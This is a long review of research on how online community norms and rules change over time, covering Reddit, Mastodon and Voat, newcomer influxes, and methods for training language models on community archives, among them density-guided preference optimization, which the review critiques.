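In most groups, subreddits added rules less often as they aged, but modifications showed no clear pattern. A study that counts only new rules could therefore miss much of what changes in an old subreddit. Reddy and thesis supervisor Eshwar Chandrasekharan also published a study of 467 communities. According to Van Koevering and colleagues, it recorded clarifications and retirements of rules as well as expansions.

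Rules appear to change more slowly on Mastodon. Muralidharan and colleagues recovered older rules for 60 servers and compared the rules at three dates. Between October 2022 and January 2023, when many people were moving from Twitter to Mastodon, 19% of the servers changed their rules. Only 10% did over the following year. The sample is small and unlikely to be representative.

Interviews suggest a reason for the difference. For *The Relational Origins of Rules in Online Communities*, Kiene, Hwang and colleagues (2026) spoke to 40 people who ran subreddits, fan wikis or servers on Mastodon and similar networks. The server administrators rarely changed their rules. They often vetted new members, and they could block other servers that caused trouble.

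Members' reactions to a new rule can change faster than the rule does. The paper that accompanies *Rule Taxonomy and Timelines* examined 67,545 rules from 5,225 subreddits alongside what members wrote about how their communities were run. Members' views improved immediately after moderators added a rule, but the gain faded after about six months. Approval soon after a rule change is therefore weak evidence of what members will think a year later, though the fading doesn't show that they stopped supporting the rule. They may have stopped giving moderators credit for it or found something else to complain about.

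### Rules about AI-generated content

An archive that ends before the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 cannot show how communities reacted to it. Some platforms banned AI-generated content, others encouraged it, and Reddit left the decision to each subreddit.

Lloyd and colleagues compared the rules of 227,737 English-language subreddits in July 2023 and November 2024. The number with a rule about AI more than doubled in those 16 months but was still only about 2,700, or 1.2% of the total. Among the largest 1% of subreddits, 17% had such a rule. Most subreddits publish no rules. Of those that did in November 2024, about 4% had one about AI.

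Rules about AI content were most common in communities about art and celebrities and less common in social support communities. They covered images more often than other content, and communities usually justified them by citing quality and authenticity. Some rules banned AI content outright, others allowed it under certain conditions, and others required people to disclose it.

The doubling measures how quickly moderators wrote rules, which may differ from how quickly members formed opinions. In earlier interviews by Lloyd and colleagues, moderators said they were writing explicit AI rules to clarify norms. Some subreddits without such a rule may remove AI images under an older ban on low-effort posts, and others may never have received AI images.

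It is also unclear whether an AI rule counts as norm drift. Members of an art forum may always have expected people to post their own work, in which case the rule applies an old expectation to a new kind of content. But some members might now reject an image they would have welcomed in 2021, because they suspect software made it. That would be norm drift, since they would be judging the same picture differently.

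In either case, a model trained on a 2021 archive has no examples to learn from. The model's own posts may also break the new rule. If a subreddit bans AI-generated text, every comment a model writes there is a violation, even if it matches the community's tone perfectly.

### Rule changes without norm changes

Moderators may edit a rules page even when members' expectations haven't changed. One Reddit moderator told Kiene and colleagues that the team rewrote its rules to match how it was already applying them. The leaders of a fan wiki overhauled theirs partly to write down unwritten rules. In such cases, dating the norm from the rules page would place it too late.

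Other communities adopt rules to impress outsiders. Several Mastodon administrators copied the rules of mastodon.social, one of the earliest and largest servers, partly because servers can cut off others that seem badly run. Copied rules may not match what members expect.

Moderators who run several subreddits can also carry rules from one to another. In Van Koevering and colleagues' analysis, subreddits that shared moderators with one that already had an off-topic rule had about 2.3 times the odds of adopting such a rule. Sometimes a single person decides, as when the founder of one fan wiki returned after six months away, judged the rules too lax and changed them without consulting the other administrators.

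Expectations or enforcement can also change while a subreddit's rules page stays the same. After Reddit introduced a site-wide hate speech policy in June 2020, subreddits became much less likely to adopt hate speech rules that other subreddits already had. Van Koevering and colleagues suggest that local rules were less necessary once Reddit was enforcing its own. The overall restrictions had tightened, but someone who counted only new local rules might conclude that Reddit had become more tolerant of hate speech.

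The wording of a rule also shows little about how strictly moderators apply it. In *Multilingual Content Moderation*, Ye, Sikka and colleagues (2023) found that moderators in 56 subreddits removed from 0% to 21.74% of comments, depending on the subreddit, and thought differences in enforcement were probably one reason. On r/ChangeMyView, where Koshy and colleagues found moderators stricter on Rule 1 than users expected, the moderators could become twice as lenient without changing the rule's wording. A model that looks up the current rules before it replies would pick up a new ban immediately but could miss a change in enforcement.

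Some rule changes follow changes in a community, though even these mainly show what leaders thought the community needed. Leaders told Kiene and colleagues that they often changed rules when their communities grew or declined, and more rarely after new people took over. A wiki about popular trends banned pages about people's own style after an influx of newcomers began creating them. When a television series ended and activity on its subreddit fell, the moderators discussed relaxing the rules to allow fan fiction and memes.

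Polls of members are better evidence. In a subreddit where people trade goods by mail, members voted in new leaders after the old ones failed to protect them from scams. The new leaders invite feedback every month and hold a poll when people seem unhappy with a rule. Many polls end close to 50/50, and the leaders then hold another a month later. When there is a clear majority, the poll gives both a date and a measure of support among the members who voted.

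## What happens to norms when many newcomers arrive at once

Community leaders often change the rules when membership grows. The best-known story of growth overwhelming a community's norms comes from Usenet. In the 1980s and early 1990s, most of its users were computer professionals and hobbyists. Each September, a new class of North American university students gained access, broke the forums' customs and annoyed the regulars. Over time, they either learned the customs or left.

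From late 1993, commercial providers connected customers to Usenet all year round, so newcomers kept arriving. In January 1994, a Usenet member wrote that September 1993 would go down in history as the September that never ended. "Eternal September" became the name for a lasting flood of newcomers that overwhelms a community's norms. The phrase was already in use when America Online, which often gets the blame, opened its connection to Usenet in March 1994.

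The story implies a claim that researchers can test, which is that a large, sustained influx permanently changes a community's norms. In an ordinary September, the students learned or left faster than new ones arrived. Lin, Salehi and colleagues (2017), in *Better When It Was Smaller?*, give a simple equation for this kind of turnover:

$$N_{t+1} = (1-p)\,N_t + c$$

If each member has a chance *p* of leaving in a given month and *c* newcomers join each month, a community settles at *c*/*p* active members. With *p* at 20% and *c* at 1,000, that is 5,000 members, a fifth of whom joined that month. If arrivals then jump to 10,000 a month, 71% of active members are new in the first month. After a year, there are about 47,000 active members and the share of new ones is back to 21%, but fewer than 1% of members were there before the jump.

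Real veterans probably leave more slowly than this. Still, the example shows why the first few months are important. Most people are learning the norms while most of those around them are also new.

### Ten subreddits that Reddit promoted

Reddit used to subscribe every new account automatically to a set of default subreddits, which it also showed to logged-out visitors. Reddit's administrators usually decided which subreddits to add and when, so the resulting growth was not caused by a recent change in the community itself. Lin and colleagues studied ten subreddits that became defaults in July 2013 or May 2014, using 45.7 million comments from 2011 to 2016. One of them, r/NotTheOnion, grew from about 240,000 subscribers to over 3 million in a year.

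Lin and colleagues compared the year before the change with a six-month transition and the year after that. The average comment score fell by 0.35 points during the transition, from a baseline of about 4.9, and then rose to 0.30 points above the baseline. Complaints, which they detected from phrases such as "shitpost" and "stupid post", fell from about 1.2% of comments to 1.1%. The subreddits' topics did not become more like those of Reddit as a whole. They concluded that the communities stayed high-quality and similar to how they had been before.

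The recovery in scores is weak evidence that newcomers adopted the old norms. More voters can raise the average score without any change in attitudes, as probably happened across Reddit between 2008 and 2012. Lin and colleagues also looked at r/facepalm, a subreddit of similar size that had not become a default. Its scores rose steadily and complaints fell slightly, so it differed from the default subreddits only in lacking their temporary dip in scores. Lin and colleagues took this as support for their findings, but it suggests that the default subreddits might have improved just as much without the influx.

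An average score can also stay level while a norm reverses. Suppose the regulars on a science forum upvote careful answers and downvote jokes, and newcomers do the opposite. Before the influx, most comments are careful answers and score well. Afterwards, most comments are jokes, and they score just as well because newcomers cast most of the votes. Lin and colleagues did not separate regulars from newcomers, and they acknowledge that newcomers may have outvoted dissatisfied regulars.

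The topic result is limited in a different way, because it reflects only how far each subreddit's mix of topics was from Reddit's overall mix. That distance barely changed, but a subreddit's mix can change a great deal and still end up equally far from the average. Topics also reveal little about norms, as the football subreddit showed.

The influx did change where people commented. As a subreddit gained active members, its commenters concentrated on a smaller share of its posts, most strongly when the subreddit was small. An archive from after an influx may therefore contain many more votes, but a larger share of them could come from a few popular threads.

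The study also measured moderation and found that the average score was 0.61 points higher in months when deletions exceeded about 10% of a subreddit's comments. Some of this difference may arise because deleted comments stop collecting downvotes. According to the paper's abstract, strong moderation also kept complaints low, but the analysis found no statistically significant link between the two.

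### How r/NoSleep kept its main rule

One of the ten subreddits was r/NoSleep, where people post original horror stories and commenters must act as if the stories really happened. Asking whether a story is true or complimenting the author on it breaks the rules. Newcomers could easily break this norm without knowing it existed.

*Surviving an "Eternal September"* (Kiene, Monroy-Hernández and Hill, 2016) draws on interviews with 12 people involved with the subreddit r/NoSleep, including readers, writers and moderators. A Community Data Science Collective blog post with the same title reports that r/NoSleep grew from about 240,000 subscribers to over 2 million in the year after it became a default subreddit. Interviewees said that the community had become bigger but not necessarily worse, and that commenters were still playing along with the stories.

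The researchers proposed that three features protected r/NoSleep. First, its moderators were strict and well organized. They recruited more moderators because they knew the surge was coming, and they used a private subreddit to agree on how to enforce the rules. Second, ordinary members shared a strong sense of what the community was for, so they downvoted and reported comments that broke the illusion. Third, software caught obvious violations, reminded people of the rules in the comment box, and limited writers to one story every 24 hours.

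Interviews are useful for finding possible explanations, but these interviews may be too favorable. Only one of the 12 people described himself as a former member, and people who disliked the changes were more likely to have left. Participation also grew less than the subscriber count. Lin and colleagues found that the number of people commenting each month jumped when r/NoSleep became a default, but then grew by only 8% over the following year, while on r/DataIsBeautiful it tripled. Some r/NoSleep subscribers who didn't comment may still have voted.

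The influx did change one of r/NoSleep's norms. Stories already had to be believable, but after the newcomers arrived, moderators explicitly banned supernatural ones, such as stories about demons or vampires. A moderator said the team had tightened the rules because of the new subscribers. This annoyed some established writers, who thought they could make such stories believable. A model trained only on stories from before May 2014 could have written a vampire story that older members would have enjoyed but the new rule forbade. Newcomers can therefore make an archive outdated even when a community successfully resists their tastes, because the community may change its rules to do so.

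Kiene and Hill (2017), in *Testing Our Theories About Surviving an "Eternal September"*, welcomed Lin and colleagues' study of ten subreddits as a test of these three explanations. It was only a partial test, because the study measured how much moderators deleted but not whether members felt a shared sense of community. All ten subreddits also had Reddit's voting and reporting tools, so the study could not show what would have happened without them.

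### How Voat became more toxic

The best evidence for a lasting change comes from Voat, a copy of Reddit with very little moderation that ran from 2014 to 2020. A wave of new users reached Voat after Reddit banned each of these forums: r/fatpeoplehate (June 2015), a forum about the Pizzagate conspiracy theory (November 2016), the QAnon forum r/GreatAwakening (September 2018) and the pro-Trump forum r/The_Donald (June 2020).

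*Reddit Deplatforming and Toxicity Dynamics on Generalist Voat Communities* (Tomašević, Vranić and colleagues, 2025) measured toxicity in six of Voat's general-interest forums, including /v/funny and /v/gaming, with a classifier that scores each comment from 0 to 1. The average score rose from about 0.12 in late 2015 to over 0.24 by mid-2018, then leveled off at around 0.25. On /v/funny, it more than doubled over three years, while Reddit's r/funny stayed flat at about 0.13. The change was not universal, and over the whole period /v/technology was only 2% more toxic than its Reddit counterpart.

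The forums became more toxic even though newcomers rarely became central to them. The researchers linked users who replied to each other's posts, and counted newcomers as central if they had more links than 90% of existing users. In a typical month, only 3.3% of newcomers qualified, compared with the roughly 10% expected if they were as well connected as existing users.

To explain how, Tomašević and colleagues divide Voat's history into two phases, based partly on this index:

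$$\text{E-I} = \frac{E - I}{E + I}$$

*E* is the number of links between newcomers and existing users, and *I* is the number of links within either group. The index runs from −1, when all links are within groups, to +1, when all links are between them. From 2015 to 2018, it fell from −0.35 to −0.66, meaning that the share of links within groups rose from about 68% to 83%. The researchers call this phase a hostile takeover. In their account, newcomers mostly bypassed the established members and changed the forums through sheer volume.

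They call the second phase, from 2018 to 2020, a toxic equilibrium. The index rose to about +0.05 by early 2020, and toxicity stopped rising. Fewer people joined the general forums, and those who did mixed more with existing users. But many existing users had arrived after earlier bans, so the newcomers were joining a community that was already toxic.

This account depends heavily on who counts as a newcomer. The study applies the label to anyone who first posted in a forum after the most recent ban. Someone who first posted in October 2016, 16 months after the June 2015 ban, counts as a newcomer from that ban even if they had never used Reddit. Tomašević and colleagues acknowledge that their newcomers include people who found Voat independently. Because the study links everyone who joined after June 2015 to a ban, it has no later group of ordinary newcomers to compare with the migrants.

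The index can also change even if nobody behaves differently, because all of Voat's current newcomers become existing users in the data when Reddit bans another community. The size of each group matters too. If newcomers make up 80% of users, random replies would produce an index of about −0.36, close to where the first phase began. The fall to −0.66 probably reflects some separation, and the pattern was similar when newcomers were defined by how recently they had joined. But the mixing in the second phase did not last, and the index fell back to −0.50 after the ban of r/The_Donald.

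The timing also makes it less likely that the number of newcomers alone changed the norms. Voat's active users in these forums peaked at about 11,300 in July 2015 and then fell to between 2,000 and 3,000. Toxicity continued to rise for about three years after this peak, and its turning points did not coincide with the bans. The number of existing users who remained active fell from about 800 in 2015 to 200 in 2020. Average toxicity could have risen because polite members left, rude people arrived, or the same people became ruder. Weak moderation could have contributed to all three.

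Toxicity scores measure what people wrote, not what others accepted. The best sign that norms also changed is that activity on /v/funny became fairly stable while toxicity remained high, which suggests that those who stayed could at least tolerate it. A model trained on the forum's early archive would probably have been much more polite than its later members.

### Learning before the first comment

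Communities constantly gain members without losing their norms, so most newcomers must adapt, leave or already be a good fit. Rajadesingan, Resnick and Budak (2020), in *Quick, Community-Specific Learning*, measured how much each of these contributed to keeping norms stable in 65 political subreddits. They chose subreddits whose toxicity had stayed above or below average for at least three months between April 2017 and February 2018.

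The table shows how much each process moved newcomers toward a subreddit's own level of toxicity. A value of 0.59 means that for each percentage point a subreddit was above or below the average, the process moved its newcomers 0.59 points in the same direction. The last column gives the change in percentage points for r/NeutralPolitics, where 4.2% of comments were toxic, compared with 22.2% across political subreddits.

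| Process | What the researchers compared | Effect per point | r/NeutralPolitics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-selection | Joiners and non-joiners, in other subreddits | 0.28 | −2.9 |
| Learning before the first comment | Joiners' first comment and their earlier comments elsewhere | 0.59 | −13.2 |
| Selective staying | First comments of people who returned and people who didn't | 0.10 | −0.8 |
| Learning after the first comment | Joiners' first comment and all their comments that month | About 0 | +0.7 |

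Most of the adjustment happened before people received any feedback on their comments in the subreddit. They may have read the rules, watched how others behaved or lurked for months before posting. People who were polite on r/NeutralPolitics were still as toxic as before in other political subreddits.

Missing data could explain some of this apparent early learning. The researchers could not recover 57% of the comments that moderators had removed, and automatic filters had probably deleted most of these within seconds. If the filters caught a newcomer's rude first comment, their record would start with a later, more polite one. But newcomers also matched the tone of unusually toxic subreddits, which missing toxic comments cannot explain.

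Toxicity is also easier to learn by watching than r/NoSleep's rule about pretending that stories are true. Because Rajadesingan and colleagues chose stable periods, their study can't show whether early learning continues when many newcomers arrive at once. Early learning might even speed up a change in norms, because a person who joins during an influx may be copying people who arrived last week.

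Rajadesingan and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.028) between a comment's toxicity and its vote score, though opposite voting patterns in polite and rude subreddits may have canceled each other out. Even so, the weak correlation is another reason not to conclude from the steady scores in Lin and colleagues' ten subreddits that standards of politeness stayed the same.

A randomized experiment shows that communities can influence what people learn before they comment. For *Posting Rules in Science Discussions Prevents Problems & Increases Participation*, Matias (2016) worked with the moderators of r/science, which had 13.5 million subscribers. Over 29 days, software placed a message at the top of some of 2,190 discussions. Pacific Standard's *A Simple Way to Reduce Harassment in Online Discussion Groups* reports that the message listed the kinds of comments moderators would remove,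 such as jokes and medical advice, and mentioned that the subreddit had 1,200 moderators.

Without the message, a first-time commenter had a 52.5% chance of following the rules. With it, the chance was about 8 percentage points higher, and the number of comments from newcomers rose by 70%. The total number of violations may therefore have gone up. At these rates, moderators would remove about 48 of 100 newcomer comments in a discussion without the message, and about 66 of 170 in the same discussion with it.

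Matias could not tell whether the message changed people's behavior or attracted people who were already more willing to follow the rules. Either would help a community keep its norms. But the experiment ran for a month in a subreddit with an unusually large team of moderators, so it doesn't show that such a message could protect a community with few moderators from a sustained influx.

Some newcomers leave without adapting. In *Effects of Mainstream Visibility on Conspiracy Communities*, Attanasio, Corso and colleagues (2025) studied r/conspiracy in 2019, when the death of the financier Jeffrey Epstein brought it to Reddit's homepage. People who first posted in the month after his death wrote less like established members than people who had arrived between his arrest and his death, and they left sooner. Some of the earlier group may have been returning members, because the data began in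 January 2019 and didn't include older posts. But the result fits the usual pattern on Usenet each September, when new university students arrived and many of those who didn't fit in soon left.

### A model in which influence runs both ways

If people bring habits from elsewhere, they may change a community while they are adapting to it. Koshy, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Group Socialization in Online Communities*, tested this idea on the words in Reddit comments. Their model treats each person's language as a mixture, which can be written as

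$$P(w \mid u, r) = \pi_0\,\psi_r(w) + \sum_{s \in E(u)} \pi_s\,\theta_s(w)$$

This is the probability that user *u* writes the word *w* in subreddit *r*. ψ_r is the subreddit's own vocabulary, *E*(*u*) is the set of subreddits where the user commented in the previous month, and θ_s is the vocabulary of each subreddit *s* in that set. The weights π add to 1, and π₀ is the share of words that come from ψ_r.

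Suppose a slang word makes up 1% of the words in a newcomer's previous subreddit and is not part of the new one's vocabulary. The word will make up 0.15% of what the newcomer writes there if π₀ is 0.85, and 0.6% if π₀ is 0.40. The same newcomers can therefore change one community's language four times as much as another's.

The researchers tested the model on subreddits that opened in 2018 and grew quickly. The abstract mentions 112 of them, but 100 remained after filtering. They compared it with two one-way models, one in which everyone fully adopts the local vocabulary and one in which people use only words from their previous subreddits. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts new comments better. A perplexity of 700 is equivalent to the uncertainty of choosing among 700 equally likely words.

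The two-way model scored 659 overall (lower is better), compared with 735 for full adoption and 822 for no adoption. But most of its lead over full adoption came from August 2018, when the scores were 994 and 1,456. In the other six months, the lead was 2% or less. For most of these subreddits, assuming that newcomers adopt the local vocabulary was nearly as accurate.

In a separate test on nine subreddits, the share of local vocabulary averaged 0.85 in the three where the researchers expected the most conformity (including r/AskHistorians and r/ChangeMyView) and 0.40 in the three where they expected the least (including r/pics). In seven of the nine, people used less of the local vocabulary in their first five comments than later.

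The model shows how newcomers can change the words that appear in a community, but not whether they change its norms. Koshy and colleagues fitted the model to each month separately and did not follow a subreddit's own vocabulary over time, so they could not tell whether veterans had picked up the newcomers' words. An earlier study they describe, *Not What it Used to Be* (Atcheson, Koshy and Karahalios, 2024), did look at change over time. It found that growing subreddits became slightly less distinctive in their language, but found no consistent pattern in whether newcomers or long-standing members were responsible.

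### Moderation, relative size and shared habits

The default subreddits and Voat had different outcomes, but this comparison alone cannot establish which condition was responsible, because the communities differed in several ways. The subreddits had active moderators, whereas Voat had very little moderation. Automatic subscription brought in new Reddit users in general, while many of Voat's newcomers probably came from the same banned communities and already shared norms.

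Moderation has the most support. Interviews, the link between deletions and vote scores, and the r/science experiment all suggest that it helps. But only the experiment was randomized, and it tested announcing the rules in a community that was already heavily moderated. None of these studies varied the strength of moderation during an influx.

There is less evidence on relative size. /v/funny had about 43,000 users over its entire history, while r/funny averaged 250,000 active users a month, so even a small fraction of Reddit's users could overwhelm /v/funny. *Nobody Wants to Work Anymore* (2022) describes research by Chan and colleagues in which sudden spikes in users disrupted large communities less than small ones, though temporary disruption does not show that norms changed lastingly. Several default subreddits gained many times more subscribers than they had started with, apparently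 without collapsing, so a high ratio of newcomers to existing members is probably not enough by itself to make a community collapse.

Whether newcomers already share norms may matter just as much. *Making Sense of Audience Change* (2026) describes a study of mergers between guilds (organized groups of players) in the online game World of Warcraft. The outcomes depended partly on the newcomers' existing relationships and practices and on how compatible the two cultures were. Koshy and colleagues' mixture suggests one reason. The outside habits of newcomers from hundreds of different subreddits partly cancel out, while those of newcomers from a single subreddit push the community in the same direction. Researchers could test this by comparing influxes of similar size from one community and from many, but neither the default-subreddit studies nor the Voat study did so.

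## Learning a community's norms from what it accepted in the past

After an influx of newcomers, a community's archive can contain replies from before and after its norms changed. What a model learns from this mixture depends on how its training method treats the older replies. In March 2026, Gerard and Volkova published density-guided response optimization, a method that learns from past replies alone, without any record of which ones people preferred over others.

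The method is meant for communities where collecting ratings would be expensive or harmful. The main example is support groups for people with eating disorders, where asking members to rate distressing posts could traumatize them again.

### From old replies to preference pairs

The method starts with a collection of accepted replies, each stored with its context, meaning the post or conversation it answered.

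1. An encoder computes an embedding for every context and every reply.
2. For a new context, software finds the 150 most similar past contexts and collects the replies that people gave there.
3. It scores each candidate reply by how densely the collected replies cluster around it.
4. It pairs a high-scoring candidate with a lower-scoring one and marks the first as preferred.
5. DPO trains the language model on these pairs as if people had chosen the winners.

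The score in the third step is a kernel density estimate:

$$s(x \mid h) = \log\Bigg(\frac{1}{|B(h)|}\sum_{j \in B(h)} K_\sigma(x, x_j)\Bigg), \qquad K_\sigma(x, x_j) = \exp\Big(-\frac{\lVert x - x_j\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\Big)$$

Here *h* is the new context, *B*(*h*) is the set of nearest past contexts, *x* is the embedding of the candidate and *x_j* is the embedding of the reply accepted in context *j*. The kernel *K* equals 1 when two replies have the same embedding and falls toward 0 as the distance between embeddings grows. The bandwidth σ controls how quickly it falls, and the method sets σ from the median distance between points. A past reply at distance σ from the candidate adds 0.61 to the sum, and one at distance 3σ adds 0.01.

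The method uses only similar contexts because a reply that suits one post may be out of place under another.

### How often density agrees with votes

Gerard and Volkova first tested density on the Stanford preference pairs. They embedded all the comments in the training portion without using the votes. For each pair in the test portion, they predicted that the comment in the denser region had more votes. They compared these predictions with those of a supervised reward model trained on vote labels. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

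| Subreddit | Test pairs | Density, all contexts | Density, similar contexts | Supervised model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r/askhr | 395 | 68% | 71% | 75% |
| r/askbaking | 1,544 | 53% | 60% | 65% |
| r/askculinary | 2,563 | 51% | 57% | 72% |
| r/askhistorians | 164 | 60% | 72% | 74% |
| r/changemyview | 1,836 | 57% | 61% | 68% |
| r/asksocialscience | 188 | 59% | 64% | 80% |
| r/asksciencefiction | 1,987 | 49% | 65% | 72% |

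These figures come from the paper's tables, which don't always match its text. The text gives the lowest accuracy as 58% and names five subreddits, but two of them (r/legaladvice and r/explainlikeimfive) are missing from the results.

On average, density in similar contexts was right 64% of the time and the supervised model 72%. Density therefore achieved about two thirds of the supervised model's gain over guessing, which is a good result for a method that uses no votes. It did much worse on r/askculinary, gaining 7 points over guessing while the supervised model gained 22. The results for the smallest subreddits are also less certain than they look. The paper gives a margin of one percentage point for r/asksocialscience, but with 188 pairs the standard error alone would be about 3.5 points.

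Next, the researchers used density to pick the winners in the training pairs and trained a language model on them with DPO. They report the model's accuracy as a percentage of that of a model trained on real votes, and conclude that density recovers a substantial fraction of it. Such percentages can make a model look better than it is, because guessing is right half the time. If the model trained on real votes were right 65% of the time, guessing would already reach 77% of its accuracy.

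The final test covered communities without preference labels: eating disorder support groups on three platforms, and VKontakte groups that document an ongoing conflict. Three language models compared replies on relevance and authenticity. The table shows how often they preferred the density-trained model's replies to those of each alternative.

| Community | Untrained model | Model shown examples in its prompt | Model fine-tuned on community text |
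|---|---|---|---|
| Support groups, Reddit | 75.4% | 65.8% | 53.8% |
| Support groups, forums | 72.2% | 64.1% | 57.6% |
| Support groups, Twitter | 76.1% | 66.3% | 56.9% |
| Conflict groups, VKontakte | 80.7% | 59.9% | 55.3% |

The last column is the most informative because the fine-tuned model learned from the same community text without using density. The advantage there is real but small. For the Reddit groups, the table lists 53.8%, but the running text gives 58.8%. The text also reports a *p*-value below 0.001, whereas the table's figure and margin imply about 0.02.

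The judges were a reasonable substitute for human judges. On 200 examples, their combined verdict matched the majority view of three human experts 78% of the time, though the experts agreed only moderately with one another.

### Typical replies and approved replies

The main objection to the method is that density measures how typical a reply is, not whether the community approves of it. If half the replies on a forum were one-line jokes that members tolerate but scroll past, and one in fifty were a detailed answer that everyone admires, the jokes would have the higher density.

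Park and colleagues used return potential curves that keep how common a tone is separate from how readers receive it. They found that most real comments on r/shittyaskscience were sarcastic and most on r/askscience were serious. Density would capture that difference, but not how readers of each subreddit would receive the less common tone.

Gerard and Volkova argue that density does reflect what communities prefer. In their test on the Stanford pairs, density was more accurate when one comment had many times more votes than the other. Across all the subreddits, the correlation between accuracy and the strength of voters' preference was 0.48. The table shows a statistically significant correlation in four of the seven subreddits, although its caption gives the number as five. They reason that if density merely favored certain replies regardless of context, its accuracy would not rise as voters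 agreed more.

This argument rules out a bias that has nothing to do with votes, but it doesn't show that density measures approval. Any feature that correlates with votes would produce the same pattern. If readers usually upvote longer comments, for example, a rule that always picks the longer one will do best where the difference in votes is largest. The result shows that typical replies tended to get more votes in these subreddits, but it can't show what happens where typicality and approval differ.

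The other tests don't settle the question either. Both comments in every Stanford pair had upvotes, so the data contain no clear rejections. In the support groups, the judges defined authenticity as consistency with the community's usual tone, which is close to typicality.

Older research suggests that whether typical comments are also approved depends on what is typical about them. In *Characterizing the Language of Online Communities and its Relation to Community Reception*, Tran and Ostendorf (2016) studied discussion threads in eight subreddits from January 2014 to January 2015. To measure style, they kept 854 common or community-specific words and replaced all others with their parts of speech. In all eight subreddits, threads closer to the usual style tended to have higher scores, with correlations from 0.13 to 0.53.

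Threads on a subreddit's usual topics were not received better. The correlation between topic similarity and reception was significantly negative in four subreddits and not significant in the other four. On r/changemyview, the correlation with reception was 0.17 for style and −0.31 for topic. Readers there may have liked familiar ways of arguing but been tired of familiar subjects.

Tran and Ostendorf scored whole threads with at least 100 comments, so their results may not apply to single replies. But their results are consistent with the density study, where density was more accurate in every subreddit when replies were compared only across similar contexts instead of all contexts. Limiting the comparison this way removes some of the differences in topic.

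### When most of the archive follows an old norm

Typical replies are especially likely to differ from approved ones just after a norm changes, because most of the archive still follows the old norm. The density formula, like the DPO loss, contains no dates.

Suppose an archive contains 1,000 accepted replies to similar posts. The oldest 900 are sarcastic and the latest 100 are plain, and members now reject sarcasm. If the two styles form tight clusters far apart in the embedding space, a sarcastic candidate has 900 close neighbors and a plain one has 100. The average kernel values are 0.9 and 0.1, so the sarcastic candidate's density is nine times higher. Using only the 150 nearest contexts doesn't help if their replies have the same mix, about 135 sarcastic and 15 plain.

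An encoder may separate the styles less clearly. If the clusters are only one bandwidth apart, each sarcastic reply also adds 0.61 to the plain candidate's sum, and each plain reply adds 0.61 to the sarcastic candidate's. The sums are then about 961 for the plain candidate and 646 for the sarcastic one, a ratio of 1.5. The preference pair doesn't change, because it records only which candidate scored higher.

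Using density to choose the preferred response can therefore favor an old norm more strongly than using votes does. In the earlier example, the archive had 70 old judgments for sarcasm and 30 new ones against it, and DPO moved the model toward a 70% preference for sarcasm. With density, the sarcastic response is preferred in nearly every pair that contains both styles, so training pushes the preference toward 100%.

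Rejecting sarcastic comments doesn't lower sarcasm's score either, because the formula counts only accepted replies. A sarcastic comment that moderators remove today adds nothing, but the 900 accepted earlier still count. Plain replies must reach 900 before the two styles score equally. If the first 100 took four months, the other 800 would take another 32 months at the same rate.

This example assumes that people keep posting about the same things. If a forum's norms and topics change together, the contexts nearest to a new post will mostly be recent, and so will their replies. The method is therefore most likely to give outdated results on subjects that come up every year.

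The published tests could not have revealed this problem. Gerard and Volkova don't describe any of their test splits as chronological. Their training and test sets are the same sizes as the ones Stanford published, which divide posts by ID, so the test may score a comment from 2015 against replies written in 2022. For the support groups, the competing model was fine-tuned on the same archived text, so beating it doesn't show whether either model was up to date.

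One of their results suggests that a smaller and more recent archive might be enough. On r/changemyview, 250 training pairs gave 95% of the method's best accuracy, although more than 38,000 were available. Reaching the same level on r/askhistorians took 1,450 pairs. The 95% figure makes the loss look small, but 95% of 61% is 58%, which loses over a quarter of the gain over guessing. Even so, a busy community could probably drop its oldest replies or give them less weight. The researchers tested how the amount of data affected accuracy, but not how its age did.

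### Where the authors would not use it

Gerard and Volkova recommend density-guided training only for stable communities with established norms, enough data, and values that suit the model's purpose. They think people still need to supply explicit judgments for communities that are small, polarized or changing rapidly. They include ongoing monitoring for drift among the minimum requirements for deployment, but don't specify what to monitor or when to retrain.

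The paper doesn't test whether norms were stable in any of its communities, so it is unclear whether those communities meet the first condition. Groups that document an ongoing conflict might change their expectations whenever the conflict changes.

The method also reproduces harmful norms. If a support group tolerated dangerous dieting advice for years, similar advice would score well. Coordinated accounts could have the same effect by creating or promoting many similar replies. The researchers say that any correction has to come from outside the method, such as from filtering the data.

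Density is also unreliable when no candidate resembles anything in the archive. In one case, a language model had generated two candidate replies to a post about whether pharmacies could safely sell their own versions of the weight-loss drug semaglutide. One asked whether there was a shortage of the drug, which the post had already mentioned, and the other explained the keto diet. Both were poor, but the method ranked the keto reply higher. A new subject could easily cause this kind of failure, because an old archive would contain few relevant replies.

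### Other ways to train on community data

Most related methods use votes. Anthropic's *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) trained preference models on votes from Reddit and the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange before training them on other preference data. *Axiomatic Preference Modeling for Longform Question Answering* (2023) found that a model trained only on Stack Exchange upvotes could rank human answers to a different question above machine-written answers that drew on relevant evidence. Such a model may have learned what a popular Stack Exchange answer looks like without learning to check whether it answers the question.

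*ComPO* (Kumar, Park and colleagues, 2024) accounted for differences between communities by adding the subreddit's name to each prompt. The researchers built over a million preference pairs from 187 subreddits with the same rule as the Stanford dataset. Human raters preferred the resulting model's answers 46.5% of the time and those of a model trained without the names 37.1% of the time, with the rest ties. When the researchers gave their model the name of a random subreddit, its answers won only 41% to 48% of comparisons with its answers under the right name. The subreddit's name doesn't indicate the year, but the year could be added to the prompt too, much as Park and colleagues gave their vote predictor the time of posting.

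In *PrefPalette*, Li, Sclar and colleagues (2025) trained small models to recognize 19 qualities of a comment, such as humor, formality and respect for tradition. A larger model then learned how much each quality counted in each subreddit. Given two comments, it picked the one with more votes 84.9% of the time across 45 subreddits, compared with 57.9% for GPT-4o without such training. The pairs differ from those in the density study, so these figures don't show which method is better. But a separate weight for each quality could make a change in norms easier to understand. If a subreddit's members tired of sarcasm, a model trained on newer votes might give sarcasm a different weight, whereas a density score would not show which quality had changed.

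*COMMUNITY-CROSS-INSTRUCT* (He, Chu and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that uses no votes. The researchers gave GPT-4o batches of 50 posts and comments on one topic from each of several subreddits. GPT-4o wrote questions that the communities would answer differently, along with each community's answer, and the researchers fine-tuned smaller models on these questions and answers. Each batch was a random sample from up to four years of discussion, so an answer could blend views from before and after a change in norms.

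On multiple-choice questions, a fine-tuned Llama 3.1 model gave the expected answer 60.2% of the time for political subreddits and 69.2% for diet subreddits. The original model, when just told which subreddit to imitate, scored 61.6% and 65.8%. GPT-4o wrote both the training material and the expected answers, so the test partly measures agreement with GPT-4o.

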